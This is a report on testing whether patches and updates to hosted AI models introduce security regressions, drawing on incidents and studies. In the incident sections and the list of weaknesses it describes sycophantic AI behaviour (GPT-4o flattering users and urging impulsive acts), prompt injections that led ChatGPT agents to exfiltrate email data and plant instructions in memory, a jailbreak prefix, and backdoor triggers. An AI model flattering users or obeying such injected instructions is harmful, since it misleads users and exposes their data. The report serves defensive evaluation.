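# Verifying that security patches and updates to hosted AI models have not introduced new vulnerabilities

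## What changes when a hosted model is updated, and what the buyer can see

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a vendor's servers. A customer's software sends it text over the internet and receives text back, but the customer never holds a copy of the model. Vendors often fix bugs, add filters against misuse, and replace a model with a retrained successor. Any of these changes, including security patches, can introduce a security regression, meaning a weakness that is new or worse than in the previous version.

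Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that a company can version, test and explicitly adopt each change in the ordinary software it depends on, but a hosted model can change while its name and internet address stay the same. The buyer must then judge the update from outside, using its own tests and whatever evidence the vendor and independent auditors can supply.

### The path of a request

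Suppose a company's program asks a hosted model to summarise an email. The program sends the vendor the email, the company's instructions, the name of a model and a few settings. The vendor's router picks the server, and sometimes the model, that will handle the request. A safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, screens the text for misuse. The vendor may add its own instructions. The model then uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate from the combined text a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Sampling code picks one token, and the calculation repeats until the answer is complete. A classifier may also screen the answer and can stop it partway through.

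The order of these steps varies between vendors. The serving stack is everything around the weights: the router, classifiers, hidden instructions, sampling code, and inference engine (the program that runs the calculation). The vendor can change any part of the stack, as well as the weights.

Routing alone can send two identical requests down different paths. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A router can also switch models. Under OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* policy, requests that automated systems classify as risky cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2 instead of the model the customer chose. When OpenAI wrote that policy, only a test version of its coding tool, Codex, notified users of the switch. OpenAI also continuously retrained ChatGPT's router on users' behaviour, according to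 *GPT-5*, its safety report on that model, but developers who paid for direct access could choose the model themselves.

A classifier's decision is easier to see, because when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the customer's program receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also describes an optional retry on another model, with the response naming the model that answered. For about an hour after that, the conversation may go straight to the substitute. A buyer who sends attack prompts to Claude Fable 5 may therefore be measuring its classifier, or the substitute, and learning little about Fable 5's weights. The classifiers also check files, search results and whatever else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*,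 so a stranger's email could trigger a block.

Hidden instructions are harder to track. Anthropic starts every conversation in its own apps with a system prompt, a set of instructions that it revises from time to time. These revisions do not affect the API, the interface through which a customer's own program sends requests. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version for each current model and leaves others unpublished. OpenAI's API has carried hidden text, if developers' reports are right. *TO OPENAI*, a user's complaint on the company's forum from August 2025, quotes a message that gave GPT-5 the current date and told it to avoid heavy formatting. A later user complaint, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, quotes different wording, with rules about emojis and tone. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, asked for official documentation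 of everything that goes into the model. Even a date in the hidden text changes the model's input from one day to the next, without any change by the vendor.

With each answer, the buyer receives a few details about how it was produced. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists the model's name, token counts and the reason the answer ended, which may be a content filter. On request, some models also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token it produced and to up to 20 likely candidates at each position. An optional "system fingerprint" represents the server configuration. No field gives the text of hidden instructions or the version of the filters, and the vendor reports every field itself. Setting a fixed seed is meant to make repeated answers match, but OpenAI does not guarantee that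 they will.

### Four kinds of change

A software patch alters the product around the model or the engine that runs it. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a patch to Claude Code, its programming tool, that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the patch kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The bug did not affect companies that called the same models through the API.

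A vendor can also add a filter or an instruction without changing the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a security patch of this kind. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept the model's name and trained a new safety classifier, which by its account blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Customers can also receive filters on different days. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own platforms, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, so for a while two companies using the same model name could have had different filters.

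Retraining a model changes its weights and produces a new snapshot, a fixed version with its own identifier. Because every answer depends on the weights, the new snapshot may behave differently on any input. Buyers can receive it without asking if they use an alias, a model name that the vendor can point to a newer snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes claude-sonnet-4-5 as such an alias. Buyers can prevent the switch through version pinning, which means requesting a specific snapshot. Anthropic promises to keep a snapshot's weights fixed, but it can still change the infrastructure around them.

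Finally, the same weights can give different answers on different chips or at a different numerical precision. A vendor can round each weight to 8 bits to save memory and computing cost, a step called quantization. Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, which can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, and every later token then follows from the changed text. Differences in precision can also change the output without deliberate rounding. Anthropic found that some steps of its sampling on Google's chips ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. The steps sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and the sampler then excluded the most probable token.

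A buyer often cannot tell these causes from one another or from chance. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a function that queries a database. The code it wrote one day passed all their tests, but the code it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. They may be right, but ordinary randomness explains the result just as well. They ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web page that showed no fixed version identifier, and a model that writes the safe version four times in five will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

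### Weaknesses that an update can introduce

Six kinds of weakness matter most to a buyer. People often confuse the first two, jailbreaks and prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes a jailbreak, which gets a model to violate its safety rules, from prompt injection, which gets a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions.

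- Jailbreaks: a user adds "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'" to a request for a phishing page, and the model writes the page.
- Prompt injection: an email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address, and the assistant does it.
- Leaks between customers: a fault in stored memory puts one company's text into another company's answers.
- Insecure generated code: the model writes a login form that lets an attacker slip commands into the database query.
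- Backdoors, or hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input: a coding model writes sound code except in files that contain a certain comment.
- Ordinary software flaws: a server left open to the internet exposes customers' logs.

Which items on this list are at risk depends on the update. A change to the servers alone, such as a patch to session storage, can open a leak between customers, and retraining the model alone can weaken its refusals. The buyer's own tests also detect some of the six more easily than others. A buyer can use ordinary requests to attempt a jailbreak or a prompt injection, or to get code and inspect it. But a leak may depend on what another customer is doing at that moment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a backdoored model can pass standard benchmarks because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. A flaw in the vendor's servers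 may not show up in any of the model's answers.

The harm a weakness does depends on what the buyer has connected to the model. An injected sentence that may only make a chatbot write an odd summary may make an agent with write access to a database delete a table.

### What the hosted buyer loses

An administrator who patches a company's own server has the patch as a file. The administrator can compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the vendor published. The administrator can also check the signature to see who issued the file, and compare the file with the previous release to see which components differ. It is then possible to install the patch on an isolated machine and attack that machine, postpone installing the patch on the server, and restore the old version if something breaks.

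The buyer of a hosted model has no files to compare and cannot test the model offline. Every test runs on the vendor's live service, where the vendor can see it and the next request may reach a different server. If the vendor offers pinned snapshots, the buyer can stay on the old weights, or return to them, until the snapshot is retired. Pinning does not cover changes to the router, the classifiers or the sampling code, which take effect when the vendor deploys them.

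One advantage of central control is that a vendor can fix a vulnerability for all its customers at once, whereas many companies leave their own servers unpatched for months. The buyer loses the ability to delay updates, but some of those delays would only have left it exposed for longer.

### Three separate questions

Three questions about a hosted update need different evidence: whether anything has changed, whether the running system is the one the vendor names, and whether it is at least as secure as before. People often conflate these questions when arguing about updates.

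A buyer can check for changes by comparing the model's current answers, log probabilities or fingerprints with earlier ones. A difference that chance cannot explain shows that something changed, but not which component changed or whether security got better or worse.

Identity means whether the hosted model is the one the vendor says it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) deals with vendors that bill for a large model such as Llama-3.1-405B but covertly run the much smaller 70B version, or a heavily quantized copy, to save money. A search for changes would miss a substitution that had been in place since the customer's first day. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), answers alone are weak evidence of identity because similar models can behave very much alike, and many stronger methods require access that hosted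 services do not grant. Attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software or weights are running, addresses identity directly.

Neither answer settles the security question unless nothing at all has changed, in which case there can be no security regression. But a buyer cannot establish that nothing has changed from a sample of the model's outputs. A vendor that truthfully announces a new version has answered the first two questions but not the third, about security.

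### What "no less secure" means

An update can affect a model's security differently for different attacks. The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed, which is meaningful only when the attack and the rule for judging success are stated. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, $\alpha$. To define $\alpha$, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue, what attackers know and can do, and how to combine the results of several attempts into one verdict.

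The claim that a new version is no less secure then becomes an inequality for each attack $i$ on a stated list:

$$\alpha_i^{\text{new}} \le \alpha_i^{\text{old}} + \delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the tolerance, the largest worsening that the buyer will accept for that attack. The claim covers only the attacks on the list. For instance, Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the new Fable 5 classifier applies to one reported technique.

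Averaging results across attack types can hide a regression. Suppose an update cuts jailbreak success from 10% to 5% but raises prompt-injection success from 2% to 6%. The average falls from 6% to 5.5%. A company running a public chatbot with no tools may be better off, but if a company's assistant can read and send email, attempts to hijack it through prompt injection now succeed three times as often.

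The number of tries matters as much as the type of attack. If a harmful request succeeds with probability $p$ on one try, it succeeds at least once in $K$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, a number of tries Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published jailbreak study, that probability is 98%. They also ran 100 harmful prompts through two small Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings. One-try success stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. Success in at least one of 49 tries rose as sampling became more random, because the successes were spread across more prompts, and many that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

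Two versions of a model can score the same on a single try and very differently over many. In an extreme case, one version always complies with a fifth of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while another complies with each request at random one time in five. Both score 20% on a single try, but over 49 tries the first still scores 20% and the second scores nearly 100%. Because sampling code is part of the serving stack, a vendor could shift a model from the first pattern toward the second without changing the weights, and a buyer who tries each attack once would miss it.

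The rule for judging success can also mislead. Most evaluators use a program or another model as the judge, and the judge makes mistakes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true success probability of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because it errs towards "safe" on the first system's answers and towards "harmful" on the second's. An update that only rewords a model's refusals could produce such a gap, so the buyer has to check the judge against human verdicts on answers from both versions, even if it worked well on the old one.

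The tolerance cannot be zero in practice, because no finite number of trials can rule out a very small worsening. Its size should depend on the use. For an assistant that receives 10,000 malicious emails a month, one extra percentage point of injection success means 100 more hijacked sessions a month, which few companies would accept. The buyer also has to set the tolerance before seeing any results, because afterwards one can always be found that the new version meets. Once the attacks, the judge, the number of tries and the tolerance are written down, the buyer can use a statistical test to check whether the data support the claim.

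## Records of patches and updates that introduced new faults

Knowing how often updates introduce new faults would help a buyer decide how closely to check them. Researchers can work this out for open-source software because each project keeps a public log of its changes and later corrections. Vendors of hosted models do not publish such logs, so the public knows about their faulty updates only from individual incidents that a vendor or an outside researcher chose to describe.

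### Faulty patches in ordinary software

Programmers often introduce new bugs while repairing old ones. Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), examined incorrect fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), report that the earlier study found 15% to 25% of bug fixes faulty. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes Capers Jones, a consultant who collects figures on software defects, as writing that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

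Those figures cover bugs of every kind. Li and Paxson studied security patches alone, and collected 4,080 of them, for 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. To find the patches that went wrong, they searched each project's log for other changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original patch. They found several changes for 682 of the vulnerabilities. In 242 of these cases all the changes came within 24 hours, so Li and Paxson treated them as one patch delivered in pieces. From the other 440 they drew 50 at random and examined them by hand. In 26 of the 50, the first patch had left part of the hole open. In 17 it had introduced a new error, and 4 patches had done both. Scaling the 17 up to the whole collection gives the share of security patches that introduced a new error:

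$$\frac{440}{3094}\times\frac{17}{50}\approx 4.8\%$$

The same calculation gives about 7% for patches that only partly fixed the vulnerability. Fifty cases are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval around the 4.8% runs from roughly 3% to 7%. The true rate may be even higher, because the search missed corrections that did not mention the original patch. However, the new errors include crashes and broken features as well as security holes, so 4.8% is not the rate of new vulnerabilities alone.

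Developers took a median of 33 days to correct a patch that had introduced an error, and about half a year to complete one that had not fully fixed a vulnerability. A study of recent patches will therefore undercount their faults.

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) presents the first dataset of security fixes in the kernel that left part of the problem in place, and traces 26 of them to their root causes. The kernel's developers made these mistakes even though they follow a stricter process for security bugs than for others.

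The rates at which patches introduce faults in ordinary software may roughly apply to the ordinary code in a vendor's serving stack, but they are a poor guide to retraining. Half of the security patches in Li and Paxson's collection changed about seven lines of code or fewer, and 70% changed a single file, so a reviewer could read the whole change. Retraining can alter billions of weights at once, too many for anyone to review individually.

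### Patches written by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that use language models to find and repair security holes. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of how well models repair such holes, run by Off-by-1 Labs, the research unit of the password-manager company 1Password. The researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source programs, including the Linux kernel and Chrome, each of which needed changes in several places. They had ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each write 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for each of 27 combinations of prompt and setup. Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the remedy. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080 patches.

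Of these, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% fixed it but altered the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or did both. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt contained only vetted, correct information and fell to 15% when it contained incorrect information.

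CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* takes its headline from the 53.9% figure, but most of those patches simply failed to repair anything. The researchers' full paper reports that 4.5% of patches introduced a vulnerability, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post hostile to the study.

That 4.5% is probably too low. According to the blog, the two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' in only 65.9% of the cases that people reviewed. For one hole in the Linux kernel, 248 of 783 patches contained a known off-by-one error, in which a program counts one too many or one too few. The graders caught 24 of them. Adding the 224 they missed would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. The misses are understandable, because the researchers had told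 the graders to treat the kernel maintainers' fix as correct, and that fix contained the same error. The maintainers corrected it one change later.

People and models made the same mistake with the same vulnerability, but the study had no group of human programmers, so it could not compare how often each makes such mistakes. It also tested models that were no longer the strongest available. CyberScoop names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol as newer models that the researchers left out. 1Password later acknowledged feedback that its limits on tools and cost may have held the models back.

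More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile because they blocked the route of the known attack but left the dangerous code in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that executed it as code. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the input, which might stop the attack they had seen. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so that no wording of the input can do harm. A buyer cannot distinguish these two repairs by replaying the original attack.

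### Anthropic's degraded answers, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in its serving stack. Since none involved new weights, pinning a model name would not have protected customers.

One of the faults came from fixing the precision mismatch on Google's chips. The mismatch sometimes made the sampler exclude the most probable token. Anthropic's engineers noticed the problem at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of zero and added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. They deployed the new code on August 25 or 26 (Anthropic's post gives both dates).

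The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the sampler used an approximate search for the most probable tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this search return completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The bug also depended on factors that should have been irrelevant, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

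Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing more user complaints. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution. They then switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough to use.

The second fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's router started sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a one-million-token context window. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because the router tended to keep a conversation on the server where it had started,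 some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

At the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, a customer would have had trouble detecting the error. Someone who sent 100 independent test requests would have had a 55% chance that at least one went to the wrong server, and that server might still have returned a good answer.

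The third fault was a configuration error on August 25 that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on September 2.

Anthropic's usual checks did not catch these faults. Its engineers normally run benchmarks and safety evaluations, try out the system by hand, and release a change to a small group first. The evaluations gave noisy results, and they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which slowed the search for examples. Users noticed the faults first, but each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so their complaints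 did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change in traffic. It finished repairing the routing on its own platforms and on Google's cloud by September 16, about six weeks after the first fault began, and then published its detailed explanation.

These faults affected the quality of responses, and Anthropic reported no leak and no weakening of its safeguards. A sampler that drops the most probable token could in principle drop the first word of a refusal, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests this happened. A security fault could still arise in the same way, because engineers removed a protection without fully understanding what it did, and their tests did not cover the problem it had prevented.

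### Cloudflare's leak between customers, August and September 2026

On August 27, 2026, Cloudflare launched the model GLM-5.3 on Workers AI, its service for selling access to AI models. Over the following two weeks, 155 of the model's answers contained data from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source inference engine that ran the model.

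The leak came from the KV cache, the memory where a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it calculates for each token of a prompt. Storing them means the model does not have to recalculate them for every word it writes. Cloudflare used one group of chips to read prompts and fill the cache, and a second group to write answers from it. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, inference engines usually do not wipe this memory between requests. They let new data overwrite the old, which is faster and is safe as long as no request reads memory that it has not first filled.

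The failure went in four steps:

1. A customer sent a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens. Cloudflare had set the model to accept up to 1,048,576, but the cache on the first group of chips had room for only 681,280.
2. SGLang marked the prompt as rejected and put a one-token placeholder in its place. A later check tested whether the request had finished, but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request went on.
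3. The first group of chips wrote a single page of cache for the placeholder. The second group read all the pages reserved for the full prompt, and the rest of them still held other customers' data.
4. The model wrote a fluent answer from this mixture, and the customer's program received the status code for success.

Cloudflare knew before the launch that the two sizes did not match, but expected SGLang to reject long prompts with an error. Its tests checked status codes and the flow of the output, but not the content of the answers, according to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026). Another SGLang user had publicly reported the bug on July 6, seven weeks before the launch, but described it as a fault that produced garbage, and nobody had recognised that the garbage could be someone else's data.

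Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic found the leak and reported it late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day, Cloudflare reproduced the leak within 25 minutes of starting work on it. It withdrew the model at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a larger cache and a patched engine. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the bug, and the requests involved looked like ordinary use with long documents.

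Cloudflare's status page that day listed "increased errors" and did not mention data exposure. *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), an entry on the outage-tracking site IsDown, lists the incident as minor and about 5.8 hours long. The model was unavailable for roughly that time, but the leak had been open for almost two weeks. Cloudflare published a full account on October 26, nearly seven weeks later, on the same day the SGLang team published its own report. Cloudflare's post does not mention whether the company told the customers whose data had leaked or those who had received it.

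The fault arose when a model was launched rather than updated, but an update could also introduce it. Cornelißen advises SGLang operators to recheck the cache size against the permitted prompt length after every change to the weights, their numerical precision, or how the model is split across chips. A vendor could therefore reintroduce the fault by switching to a larger retrained model, even without changing the engine. The SGLang team also described a family of related faults, in which data from a cancelled request can arrive late and enter another request's cache. Default settings had allowed this since early 2025.

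A buyer's ordinary tests would almost certainly have missed the leak, because it occurred only when a prompt was roughly half a million English words long and other customers had used the same memory shortly before.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's best-known faulty update was a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It replaced the previous version on April 24 and 25, 2025, and was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI wrote on May 2, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

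The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a new reward signal to the training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In this kind of training, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the weights shift to favour answers that score well. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

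OpenAI tested the new version before release. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so there was no score to weigh against the good results, and OpenAI released the version, a decision it later called wrong.

Users noticed within days and posted examples widely. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week could have been given the old model, the new one, the new one with a changed system prompt, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it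 admitted that its release notes had not given enough information.

OpenAI treated GPT-4o's sycophancy as a safety problem, though it is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, and promised that similar behaviour could block future releases. The episode is the clearest public example of a hazard peculiar to retraining. OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o flatter people, but training it towards one goal worsened another behaviour that nobody was measuring. Retraining could weaken a model's resistance to prompt injection in the same way.

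### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, 2025

The security company Radware found a way to steal data through ChatGPT, then found another after OpenAI patched the first. Both attacks were prompt injections.

The first, ShadowLeak, worked against Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material for a report and can read the user's email with permission. An attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions in tiny or white text that a person would overlook. When the agent later read the mailbox, it could follow those instructions and send private information to the attacker, without the victim clicking anything. The data went out from OpenAI's own servers (Radware, 2025), so the theft left no visible trace on the victim's network.

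Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI told Radware of the fix on September 3, according to a copy of Radware's announcement on the site CIO Influence (2025). Radware made the flaw public on September 18, about six weeks after the patch.

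Radware (2026) announced a related attack, ZombieAgent, on January 8, 2026. OpenAI had already restricted one way the assistant could send data out, but Radware's researchers still extracted data, according to eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. They could also make ChatGPT save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, so the theft would continue in later conversations without another email. OpenAI patched this in December 2025, about four months after the first fix.

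The August patch was incomplete by Li and Paxson's definition, since it stopped the reported attack but left the assistant open to other prompt injections. It resembles the fragile patches in 1Password's test. If a buyer had replayed the original ShadowLeak email in September, the attack would presumably have failed, and the buyer might have concluded that the mailbox was safe. To test the patch properly, the buyer would have needed attacks that OpenAI had not seen when it wrote the patch.

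No model vendor currently has a complete fix for prompt injection, so this pattern of patch and bypass is likely to recur. Patching a particular attack can still be worthwhile because it makes the attacker do more work.

### Why the incidents give no rate

Li and Paxson could calculate a failure rate because they could count both the patches and the failures. Outsiders can't count either for hosted models. Anthropic described a handful of faulty changes in August 2025 but did not say how many changes it had deployed that month, so the failure rate could have been alarming (three in 30, for example) or lower than that of most software (three in 3,000).

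The count of failures is incomplete because it includes only faults that somebody noticed and described in public. People notice Thai characters in an English answer, or a chatbot that praises everything they write. They are much less likely to notice that an assistant now obeys injected instructions in 3% of cases, up from 1%. The known incidents are therefore mostly conspicuous, while many security regressions would be hard to notice.

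The record is further limited to what vendors disclose. Anthropic said that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. A list of leaks compiled from status pages in September 2026 would have omitted Cloudflare's, which was then officially described as increased errors. A buyer who ranks vendors by the number of known incidents would also favor those that keep quiet over those that publish thorough accounts of their mistakes.

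Secondary records can also overstate harm. The OECD's public database of AI incidents includes an entry titled *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), whose AI-written summary states that data thefts had already occurred before the patch. Radware's announcement describes only what the flaw "could" allow.

The incidents also give a distorted picture of vendors' tests, because a faulty update that testing catches does not become a public incident. In the Anthropic, Cloudflare and OpenAI cases, the vendor had tested the system before release and the tests had missed the fault, but these cases do not show that such tests usually fail.

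The incidents show in detail how careful companies come to release faulty updates. Cloudflare's case gives buyers a reason to check the content of answers as well as whether they arrive, and Anthropic's gives them a reason to repeat a test many times and on every platform they use. None of the vendors' accounts compares attack success rates before and after the change. Someone would have to run the same attacks against both versions to detect a drop in a model's resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection.

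## Measurements of security across successive model versions

Since 2023, several groups have run the same attacks against successive versions of a model and compared the success rates. Others have given successive versions the same programming tasks and tested the code for vulnerabilities. Most of these studies compare named versions released months apart. Such versions differ in many ways, so the results describe whole upgrades rather than single patches.

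### Changes of format that look like regressions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports an early comparison of successive model versions, in which the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without edits and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

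The objection to this result is that the code itself had not got worse. Although the prompt asked for code alone, the June snapshot surrounded its code with marks that tell a chat window how to display it, which cause an error when run. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, GPT-4 scored 52% in March and 70% in June. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but software that ran its answers directly would still have broken.

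GPT-4's security improved between March and June. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, and GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak added, the share fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5 changed little under the jailbreak (100% to 96%) and answered slightly more of the plain questions in June. Because the test used a single, publicly available jailbreak, OpenAI may simply have trained GPT-4 to recognise it.

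A small change in an overall score can hide many changes in individual answers. GPT-4's June snapshot scored about four percentage points lower on a medical licensing exam than the earlier snapshot, but 12% of its answers changed, because it corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) encountered the same formatting problem in *Robustness Over Time*, which tested how well three snapshots of GPT-3.5 labelled sentences as positive or negative. The November 2023 snapshot got 18.9% right, compared with 87.4% for its predecessor and 74.2% for its successor. Random guessing would score about 50%, so many of the answers were probably in the wrong form, and the paper reports that this snapshot often ignored the answer template.

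### Jailbreak tests of successive versions

In the same study, Liu and colleagues measured jailbreaks using a set of forbidden questions and three automated attacks. One attack mutates existing jailbreak texts, and in the other two an attacking model revises its request in response to the target's replies. GPT-4 judged all the answers.

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, which had done badly at labelling, was the hardest to jailbreak. It rejected 56% of the mutated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the snapshot before it and 25% for the one after. GPT-4's rejection rate rose from 21% to 34% to 54% over three snapshots, then fell to 14% in April 2024. The April snapshot was only a little weaker than its predecessor against the other two attacks, so a tester who used only those would have missed most of the loss. GPT-4o became more resistant to all three attacks with each of its two updates.

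Customers who requested a model by its alias did not necessarily get the most resistant snapshot. Liu and colleagues note that the GPT-4 alias still pointed to the June 2023 snapshot, which was the weakest of the four against two of the attacks. The GPT-3.5 alias moved to a newer snapshot on February 16, 2024. In the group's weekly labelling tests, accuracy on ordinary questions fell that week on three of the five tasks and rose on one. The group did not repeat the jailbreaks weekly because of the time required.

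Results for models with public weights were just as uneven. The largest chat version of Meta's Llama 3 resisted two attacks slightly better than its Llama 2 counterpart, but resistance to the third fell from 57% to 47%. Alibaba's newest Qwen model with 7 billion weights resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors. The newest with 32 billion weights rejected plain forbidden questions more reliably than before, but attacks on it succeeded more often.

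*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families that accept images as well as text. The researchers work for Appen, which supplies human-labelled data. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 726 harmful prompts, half with an image and half in text alone, and the researchers sent every prompt to every model. People, rather than a model, then rated how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had written it.

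The attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two versions of Mistral's Pixtral and from 39% to 34% between two Qwen models. The rise for GPT came entirely from image prompts, for which the rate went from 9% to 27%. With text alone, the rate fell from 30% to 26%, so testing only text would have made GPT-5 look safer than GPT-4o.

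These rates come from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives different ones for the older models. For example, for GPT-4o with text-only prompts, the appendix gives 30% and the main text gives 4.3%. In both sets of figures, the newer GPT and Claude models do worse overall, but the size of the change is uncertain. The raters also changed, from a group of 17 to a group of 12. That probably matters less, because a stricter second group would have pushed all four rates up, and two of them fell. The rates for GPT and Claude rose partly because the newer models flatly refused far fewer prompts.

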